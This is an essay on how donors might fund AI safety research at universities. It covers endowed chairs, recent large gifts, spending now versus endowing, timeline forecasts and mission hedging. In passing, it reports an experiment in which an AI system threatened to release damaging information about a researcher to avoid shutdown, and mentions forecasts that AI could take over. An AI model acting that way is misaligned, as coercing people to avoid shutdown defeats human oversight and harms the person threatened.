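Michigan State's $40,000 is a supplement that could pay for a part-time assistant, some travel and a summer's research, while the business school paid the salary from other sources. CSER could spend the same sum from the Future of Life Institute in full, and it was enough to fund a director's post for five years. A small endowment also gives a donor less control over the subject, because a department is likely to hire according to its own priorities if the university pays most of the professor's salary.

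Georgetown's $548,000 would pay for a professor and a small group. If the professor costs $250,000 a year with benefits, $298,000 is left, almost enough for three junior researchers at $100,000 each.

A donor can also give a chair more money in its early years by letting the university spend part of the gift's capital. The cognitive neurology fund at Cambridge has a permanent part and an "Operating Amount", whose capital the university may spend on the chair. If a donor gave £5 million for a chair in AI safety on those terms, £4.2 million could be permanent and £800,000 could be spent over five years. The chair would then have £328,000 a year at first, about twice what the permanent part alone would provide.

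### The chairs closest to AI safety

Of the posts at the centres described so far, the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk at Cambridge comes closest to a permanent post in AI safety. Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in software, gave what the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* calls a multi-million-dollar endowment. He asked the university to name the chair after Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, as well as himself. The chair is within CSER and covers global catastrophic risk, according to the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*.

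The chair could make a difference to CSER, which had to advertise its directorship as a one-year job in 2024. Rees called the gift a step towards making the centre a permanent feature of the university.

AI is only one of the dangers that Cambridge's Rees Feinberg chair covers. Feinberg listed floods, solar flares, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change alongside "AI run amok". An expert on volcanic eruptions or the electricity grid would fit the title as well as an AI researcher. Cambridge does not seem to have named a holder. In mid-2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Professor S. M. Amadae* listed her as CSER's director, without the Rees Feinberg title. Her research covers nuclear war, climate change and AI's effect on people's ability to manage such risks, so appointing her to the chair would keep AI among its subjects but not make it the main one.

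At Oxford, Michael and Hilary Ashall endowed a professorship of the foundations of AI, and a university fund matched their gift. The University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* describes the post as permanent and does not mention safety. The first holder, Michael Wooldridge, has worked on AI for more than 30 years and calls understanding the theory behind AI systems one of the most important challenges in science. The terms of the gift would allow such research whether it helped people prove that a system will behave as intended or build a more capable one, and it could equally do either.

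Wooldridge already worked at Oxford, which limits what the gift adds. If the university had been paying his salary from its general budget, the endowment frees that money for other purposes. A donor who endows a chair for an existing professor of AI safety might in effect be paying for a new lecturer in databases. To prevent this, the donor would need a gift agreement that commits the university to spending the money it saves on AI safety.

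Robert and Allison Bertrand endowed Georgetown's chair with a gift in September 2025. The university expected the chair to advance its work on technology and ethics, according to The Hoya, its student newspaper. But the chair's title, the Robert W. Bertrand Endowed Chair in Computer Science, does not mention ethics. Lisa Singh, the department head, said she hoped to find someone who would also work across disciplines to develop AI tools that improve people's lives. A later holder of the chair may work under a department head with different priorities.

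Michigan State's chair is the most clearly committed to the subject but has the least money. Michigan State University's *Broad College gifted $1M for endowed professorship in responsible artificial intelligence* describes a faculty position focused on responsible AI. The donor, Manoj Saxena, was the executive chairman of CognitiveScale, which marketed itself as a leader in responsible AI. The company was to provide expertise, technology and internships, so the professor would have had close ties to a firm with a commercial interest in how responsible AI is defined.

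The University of Toronto has a Hinton Chair, which Google helped to fund. It is named after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 and has since warned that the technology could escape human control. The name may attract candidates who share his worries, but it does not oblige the chair's holder to work on them.

The titles are therefore a poor guide to whether these chairs will support safety research. Only Michigan State's post has responsible AI as its stated focus, and only the Rees Feinberg chair belongs to a centre whose purpose includes reducing harm from AI.

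### The large gifts of 2025 and 2026

Gifts for single chairs are small compared with the sums American universities have recently raised for AI in general. The table sorts five of those larger gifts by where the university mentioned safety, ethics or responsible use. "Terms" means the purposes the university listed for the money, because none of the five gift agreements seems to be public.

| University | Amount | Main purpose | Safety, ethics or responsible use |
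|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | $500 million | Computer science | Unclear |
| Southern California (USC) | $200 million | AI research in health, security, business and the arts | Announcement only |
| Binghamton | $55 million | A new AI research centre | In the terms |
| Chicago | $50 million | Scholars who use AI in their own fields | Announcement only |
| Washington | $10 million | A chair, scholarships and computing | Announcement only |

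Carnegie Mellon's $500 million is part of a $3 billion gift from Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon*, reported that $2 billion would pay for a new campus in Miami and that the rest would be split evenly between computer science and other projects in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University's *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (2026) mentions technologies to address "emerging global challenges", which may or may not include AI safety. The Miami campus will start with health, national security, energy and climate, and manufacturing.

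Mark Stevens, who sits on Nvidia's board, and Mary Stevens gave the University of Southern California $200 million to recruit AI researchers who will, among other things, develop new treatments and "transform the world of business". USC's *Mark and Mary Stevens Give $200 Million to Power AI Research* cites the university's ethics institute as an example of what its staff have already created, but does not say the institute will receive any of the money. The word "safe" appears once, to describe training for the US Army.

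Chicago's gift came from Rika and Joe Mansueto and begins a plan to raise nearly $200 million for 20 scholars, or at most $10 million each. That is expensive by the university's own standards, since an earlier $75 million challenge created 30 endowed professorships, according to the Chicago Maroon. The new scholars will use computational methods in fields from medicine to the arts, according to the University of Chicago's *$50 million gift to advance UChicago research and support faculty in AI*. Both donors spoke of responsibility, and the university has said that the ethical, legal and social effects of new technology will feature prominently in its wider campaign. However, a historian who uses AI to read old manuscripts would still fit the description of the new posts.

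The University of Washington is a more borderline case. Its $10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi will help set up an AI governance committee, which might well help with safety on campus. But the chair is in "Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies", and its first holder, Noah Smith, is also vice provost for AI. His first task was a grant scheme for using AI in teaching. Because the title includes emerging technologies, a later holder might not work on AI at all.

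Only Binghamton put the subject in the name of its new centre, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research. *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (Bhrel, 2026) describes a $30 million commitment from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from New York state for capital spending, which usually means buildings and equipment. "Responsibility" could cover anything from privacy to preventing catastrophes, so the name would fit even if the centre did no research on catastrophes.

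Of the five gifts, Binghamton's had responsible AI in its terms, three had it only in the announcement, and Carnegie Mellon's is unclear. Binghamton's $55 million is about 7 per cent of the $815 million total. If the test were a stated purpose of preventing serious harm from AI systems, Binghamton's gift would be doubtful and none of the other four would clearly pass.

Five gifts are too few to support a percentage for universities in general, and these five are among the largest and best publicised. Adding Nvidia's pledge of $250 million in computing time for safety research in Britain would raise the share from 7 to 29 per cent. The Rees Feinberg endowment is missing because Cambridge has not published the amount. A 2026 gift from an anonymous couple to Tufts University, near Boston, is also missing.

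The Tufts gift also shows how far an announcement can differ from the terms. Tufts University's *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery* describes an experiment in which an AI system threatened to release damaging information about a researcher to avoid being shut down. But the purposes it lists for the endowment are research, staffing, training, events and the institute's general development. Tufts may well spend much of the money on safety, since the director of one of its AI centres has studied the risks of AI for years, but the listed purposes would not require the next director to continue.

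The count could also mislead in the other direction. A computer science school with $500 million from Griffin will probably hire some people who work on safety, whether or not he asked it to. At Carnegie Mellon's average of about $3 million per chair, a permanent chair in AI safety would use 0.6 per cent of his gift.

### Whether broad terms are a weakness

Many universities would say that broad terms are a strength. The methods of AI safety have changed quickly, and a chair reserved for one of them could soon be as out of date as Turgot's leper hospitals. Broad terms also let the electors choose the best person available, which is why Cambridge wanted its old veterinary title back. A department with only three specialists to choose from might appoint a mediocre one, who could then hold the chair for thirty years.

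This is a good argument against naming a method, but a weaker one against naming a purpose. A chair for "research on preventing serious harm from AI systems" would leave the electors free to appoint a computer scientist, a lawyer or a philosopher, and to follow the subject as it changed. It would exclude someone who designs faster chips. Leverhulme's bequest lasted because "research and education" was broad, but a donor who cares about AI safety wants to protect a particular subject, which Leverhulme's trustees were not trying to do.

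Even a chair with a clear purpose can drift from it, because people can interpret "safety" broadly. A specialist in driverless cars or network security could reasonably claim to work on safety, and a department short of staff in those areas would be tempted to agree. The donor could use the deed to specify which harms the chair should address and to require an elector from outside the university who has done research on them. The university would have to choose that elector, since George Mason's agreements with the Koch foundation showed that a donor's own nominees can cause trouble.

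The terms also control less than donors may expect. They apply when the university fills the post, but a permanent professor can change subject the following year, and academic freedom protects that choice. Someone who takes up a chair at 45 may hold it for more than twenty years, so the terms of a deed signed in 2026 might not apply again until the late 2040s. A donor who mainly wants safety research in the next decade should therefore worry less about the wording than about who the first professor will be and whether the post is new.

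Chairs in AI are too new to show whether narrow or broad terms work better, but chairs in older subjects could. Researchers could collect the deeds of endowed chairs in medical ethics, nuclear disarmament and environmental protection that have had at least three holders. Readers who had not seen the deeds would judge how much of each professor's work served the donor's purpose, and the researchers would count the years each chair stood empty. If narrowly worded chairs kept to their purpose and were filled almost as quickly as broad ones, donors to AI safety would have good reason to insist on precise terms. If narrow chairs often stood empty, or went to people who just relabelled their work, there would be a much stronger case for the broad terms that universities prefer.

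The Rees Feinberg chair may provide a little evidence sooner. When Cambridge advertises it, the job description will show how much weight, if any, the electors give to AI.

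## Whether to spend now or endow for the long term

Even a gift with the right terms can fund research at the wrong time. A £10 million endowment that pays out £400,000 a year takes 25 years to provide as much in total as a plan that spends £1 million a year for ten years, so an endowment made in January 2027 would not match that total until the end of 2051. If the ten-year plan earns a real return of 4 per cent on its unspent money, the endowment takes nearly 31 years to match it.

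### When later work is worth less

These totals count a pound spent in 2050 as equal to a pound spent in 2027. But safety research may be worth more while developers are still deciding how to build their systems. It may also stop mattering if someone solves the problem, AI systems take over the research, or a catastrophe happens.

One calculation covers both possibilities. Count the first year's spending in full, then reduce the value of each later year by a fixed percentage, *h*. If *h* is 5 per cent, either the research loses a twentieth of its usefulness every year or there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that it stops mattering. An endowment that lasts for ever is then worth

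£400,000 ÷ *h*

and the ten-year gift is worth

£1 million × (1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰) ÷ *h*

| Yearly loss of value | Ten-year gift | Endowment | Endowment catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10.0 million | Unlimited | 25 years |
| 1 per cent | £9.6 million | £40.0 million | 27 years |
| 2 per cent | £9.1 million | £20.0 million | 30 years |
| 3 per cent | £8.8 million | £13.3 million | 35 years |
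| 4 per cent | £8.4 million | £10.0 million | 45 years |
| 5 per cent | £8.0 million | £8.0 million | Never |
| 10 per cent | £6.5 million | £4.0 million | Never |
| 20 per cent | £4.5 million | £2.0 million | Never |

At 5 per cent the endowment gets very close but never catches up. If the ten-year plan also earns interest, the break-even rate falls to the real return on the investments, just under 4 per cent. An endowment does more good only if the money grows faster than the work loses value. The table slightly understates the value of endowments, since a university could put the capital to another use once AI safety no longer needed it, if the law and the gift agreement allowed.

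Economists have a more general rule for how much of a fund to spend each year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on an online forum for philanthropists, traces it to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

share to spend = (*rη* − *r* + *δ*) ÷ *η*

Here *r* is the return after inflation, *δ* is the rate at which future spending loses value, and *η* measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls as spending rises. If *η* is 1, every doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, and the best share to spend each year is *δ*. A donor who sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the work will stop mattering should spend 10 per cent of the remaining fund each year. A donor who puts the chance at 1 per cent should spend £100,000 of a £10 million fund in the first year, a quarter of an ordinary payout.

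When *δ* equals *r*, the rule sets spending at *r* whatever the value of *η*. A university that earns 4 per cent and spends 4 per cent therefore behaves as if its research lost about 4 per cent of its value every year. Tobin's trustees valued all years equally, so under this rule they should have spent less than that.

### Patient philanthropy

Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks many donors should save far more than universities do. His paper "Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World" argues that philanthropists can do more good by investing their money and spending it later, possibly much later (Inside Philanthropy, 2021).

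In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview on "patient philanthropy", Philip Trammell gave three reasons to invest money now and give it away later (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). The first is compound growth. American shares had returned over 7 per cent a year for a century, and at that rate money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. The second is that later donors will know more. Nobody could have paid for malaria nets two hundred years ago, when doctors did not know about germs. The third is that the present is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good, given how much of history may still be to come.

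His example of a hundred-year lease shows how little most people value the distant future. Leasing a piece of land for a century costs about 90 per cent as much as buying it outright, so someone who buys the land and sells the lease pays about 10 per cent of the price for the use of the land after the first hundred years.

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell models several funders paying for one public good, such as research that anybody can use. Each has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it, and unspent money earns interest. The benefit in any year depends on the funders' total spending, with diminishing returns. The funders differ only in how heavily they discount the future.

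Even a small difference in patience between funders changes how they spend. In the simplest cases, the less patient funders pay for everything at first, and the more patient ones pay for everything later. The less patient funders also gain an advantage by moving first, because if they know a patient fund will pay for the 2040s, they can spend all their own money in the 2030s.

Suppose donors now spend £100 million a year on a subject, so an extra £1 million raises the total by 1 per cent. In twenty years those donors have largely run out of money and spend £20 million a year. A donor who invested £1 million at 4 per cent has £2.2 million by then and can raise the total by 11 per cent. If each 1 per cent increase in spending is worth the same, waiting has made the gift eleven times as valuable.

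Trammell found that patience benefits a funder most when they start with a small share of the total. He has guessed that if a narrow cause has two equally large funders and one is perfectly patient, the patient one should wait about fifty years before spending anything. For broader causes, the wait could be centuries.

Trammell's proposal is very different from an ordinary university endowment, which starts paying out at once. A donor who followed his advice would put the money into an investment fund instead of opening a centre in 2027, and the fund's managers could later choose any centre or any other cause. His argument for saving therefore gives little support for tying the savings to one university.

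One such fund already exists. It began with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and aimed to raise $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy. Trammell, who sat on its management committee, expected it to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". Tallinn has tried both approaches, since he also gave the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk its seed money.

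### The case against waiting

An invested fund can grow quickly and still do less good than if it were spent now. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives the example of $10 billion invested for a century at 7 per cent, which multiplies it 868 times. But if the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, the cost of saving a life there might rise 1,400 to 2,500 times, from $3,000–5,500 to about $7.5 million. The donor would then save about 1.2 million lives in a hundred years, compared with at least 1.8 million now. The result depends heavily on how fast those countries grow, and Trammell thinks slow growth would strengthen the case for waiting.

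The same essay points out that a fund may fail before it spends anything, and that new technology may make its plans obsolete. It cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who notes that most Western democracies prohibit funds of this kind. A donor who wants money ready for an emergency can also keep it in a personal account rather than a special institution.

AI safety has no measure equivalent to the cost of saving a life. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, although sympathetic to saving, concedes that nobody has a simple model or measurement of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Estimates of that cost are mostly judgements about how AI will develop.

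Many people who worry about AI think donors have more influence now than they will have later. A few companies are choosing how to train and control very capable systems, and governments are writing their first AI laws. A good paper could affect those choices this year, but in 2040 researchers might have to persuade companies to replace products that everyone uses. Trammell would reply that people in most periods could have found reasons to think their own time was special. That is a sensible starting assumption, but good evidence about a particular technology should override it.

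Trammell's own rule may also favour spending now. When COVID-19 arrived, he advised patient donors to keep waiting, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and other donors would pay to limit it. He would make an exception for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. Human extinction would be permanent, so a patient donor who believed that AI might cause it soon, and that others were spending too little to prevent it, would have good reason to spend now.

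### What the forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

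Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR, which tests AI systems, would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Other people have shortened their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

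A larger panel gave much later dates for a different milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, said 2047.

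In the next table, we assume that a university receives £10 million in January 2027 and that work on AI safety stops mattering at the end of one of the years listed.

| Work stops mattering at the end of | Forecast | Endowment has paid | Ten-year gift has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI Futures Project | £0.4 million | £1 million |
| 2039 | Experts' earliest quarter | £5.2 million | £10 million |
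| 2047 | Superforecasters' median | £8.4 million | £10 million |
| 2050 | Experts' median | £9.6 million | £10 million |
| 2065 | Start of experts' latest quarter | £15.6 million | £10 million |

Even if the milestone arrives in 2050, the expert panel's median date, the endowment will have done slightly less good by then than the ten-year gift. But the panel also thought much later dates were possible. It gave an 80 per cent chance of the milestone this century, which with the 2050 median implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, or about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, an endowment takes around thirty years to overtake the ten-year gift but eventually does about twice as much good.

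The AI Futures Project's forecast implies a chance closer to 50 per cent within a single year. At 50 per cent a year, the endowment is worth £0.8 million, the ten-year gift £2 million, and a plan to spend everything in two years £7.5 million. A donor who believes this forecast should object to ten-year grants almost as strongly as to endowments. But it would be difficult to spend £5 million a year well. The Future of Humanity Institute could not spend its £13.3 million grant even before its faculty stopped it from hiring.

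These forecasts are also an unstable basis for a permanent decision. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey on 11 May, so its panel had not seen the METR report. Its experts expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel may well give earlier dates next time.

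Safety research could still be valuable after either milestone is reached. A centre with money in 2030 might use AI researchers to check other AI systems. If AI labour were cheap and the centre could trust the results, each pound could buy far more work than it does now, which would be an argument for saving.

Work on AI's effects on society could last longer than technical research. In the same survey, 68 per cent of the institute's experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years, while 73 per cent expected it to make them better at solving problems. Researchers will need to check whether these forecasts were right. Courts will have to decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm, and governments how to share the gains with people who lose their jobs. Most of these questions become more pressing after AI arrives. A centre like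 the Leverhulme Centre therefore has a better case for an endowment than a laboratory that studies how to control the first superhuman systems.

That case is weaker if AI comes to outperform experts at everything, because it would then outperform social scientists too, although people might still want human scholars to judge how AI should affect their lives. A fund for studying AI's social effects in 2060 would also be useless if AI caused a catastrophe before then.

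### Money from AI companies

Shares in AI companies may soon pay for much of this work. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Other employees had promised shares that could be worth billions of dollars, and the company said it would match them. Anthropic was then worth $350 billion. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

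In September, before the listing, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Smith also reported that Coefficient Giving, the new name of CHAI's main funder, was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026.

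Berger assumes that donors and foundations will hold roughly $400 billion and spend 10 per cent of it, or $40 billion, a year. The estimate builds on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the total at $370 billion. American charities received $617.2 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so another $40 billion would raise that by about 6 per cent.

The spending rate may be too optimistic. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with Berger in July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people had usually given about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. On $400 billion that would be $4 billion to $6 billion. American private foundations generally have to pay out 5 per cent, which would be $20 billion. Berger himself said the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggested.

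Many new donors may use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later. These funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026). Reich pointed out that this average doesn't show that some owners leave the money in their accounts for a lifetime. These owners may be practising patient philanthropy without having made a deliberate choice to give later.

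Reich also thought the beliefs of AI's new rich might lead them to spend much faster than earlier philanthropists. If they believe AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years, they should expect fewer causes to need charity afterwards.

A small fraction of $40 billion would transform university research. A tenth of 1 per cent is $40 million a year, enough for sixteen centres with grants the size of CHAI's latest. If that money is coming, a donor with £10 million can probably do more by giving it to a centre now than by endowing one that will soon have plenty of other funders. In Trammell's model, waiting is better when the other donors run out of money, but here they could soon become much richer.

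### Shares that rise with the danger

Relying on this wealth would tie safety work to the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. If the shares fell by half and did not recover, even a centre with ten such donors could lose most of its funding at once.

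A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares also has a conflict of interest, because they would lose money if a centre persuaded governments to halt advanced AI development. Such donors may still want the research, and some clearly do, but the Abdallas' doubts about company funding apply to large shareholders too.

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argues that some charities should seek out this kind of link, a strategy she calls "mission hedging". A foundation that fights climate change usually avoids oil shares. But if oil companies do well when they produce more oil, owning their shares gives the foundation more money when climate change is getting worse. A foundation worried about AI could hold shares in AI developers for the same reason.

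Suppose a £10 million fund faces two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances quickly, the danger is high, and each £1 million spent does three units of good. In the other, AI advances slowly and each £1 million does one unit. A diversified portfolio would grow the fund to £11 million in either future. AI shares would double in value if AI advances quickly and lose 80 per cent if it advances slowly, so their average return is also 10 per cent. If the fund puts half its money in AI shares and the rest in the diversified portfolio, it ends with £15.5 million in the fast future and £6.5 million in the slow one.

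| AI shares | Good done by diversified fund | Good done with half in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Rise when the danger is high | 22 units | 26.5 units |
| Move independently of the danger | 22 units | 22 units |
| Fall when the danger is high | 22 units | 17.5 units |

In the first case, mission hedging does about 20 per cent more good with the same average return, and in the third it does about 20 per cent less. Diminishing returns would make the second case worse than it appears in the table, because the extra money in good years would do less good than the money lost in bad years would have done.

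The third case could easily happen. A serious accident might show that AI was more dangerous than people had thought and lead governments to restrict AI companies, so their shares would fall as the need for research rose. A price war could lower profits while the technology kept advancing. Oil is simpler because an oil company's sales are closely tied to the damage from burning its oil.

University endowments are also badly suited to mission hedging. A centre cannot choose the shares in its university's investment pool. The American Economic Association reports Roth Tran's view that the strategy suits foundations with a specific cause, whereas universities have broad aims. The payout rule also delays access to gains. If a £10 million fund rose to £15.5 million in a year, a payout of 4 per cent of the three-year average value would rise only from £400,000 to about £473,000. To use the gain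 sooner, a centre would have to be able to spend the capital.

AI employees who plan to donate their shares are already hedging in this way, often with nearly all their wealth. A centre that receives their shares can sell them and keep the cash for salaries. It would still benefit if AI advanced quickly, because the donors would have more left to give.

### Evidence that could decide the question

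Donors cannot rely on investors' behaviour to decide whether to spend now or endow. *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* tried to infer how much donors should discount the future from how much ordinary investors do, and concluded that the method fails. Estimates of investors' discount rates vary with the data, and nobody knows how far a philanthropist's rate should differ from an investor's.

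A study of past grants could test whether early money is worth more. Researchers could list every AI safety grant to a university from 2010 to 2025, then ask engineers at AI companies which of the results had changed how they build or test their systems. The engineers would not be told who paid for what. If £1 million in 2014 produced much more useful work than £1 million in 2024, that would be evidence for early spending. The engineers would miss research that influenced laws, so officials would have to judge that separately.

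To assess mission hedging, researchers would need to know how AI shares respond to news about danger. Susana Campos-Martins, also of the Global Priorities Institute, proposed a way to separate events that move AI companies' shares from those that move the whole market. Researchers could use it to test whether AI shares rise or fall after a serious safety incident or a sudden advance in what AI can do. Testing a few dozen such events would show whether the first or the third row of the mission hedging table is more accurate.

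The AI Futures Project's forecast will be easier to check, since it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether a superhuman AI researcher exists. A donor who is unsure can give money that the university may spend in full, and agree to review the plan in January 2028. If progress has slowed by then, the donor and the university can still endow what is left. Switching from a permanent endowment to spending would be much harder, because an English university would need the Charity Commission's authority to spend the capital.
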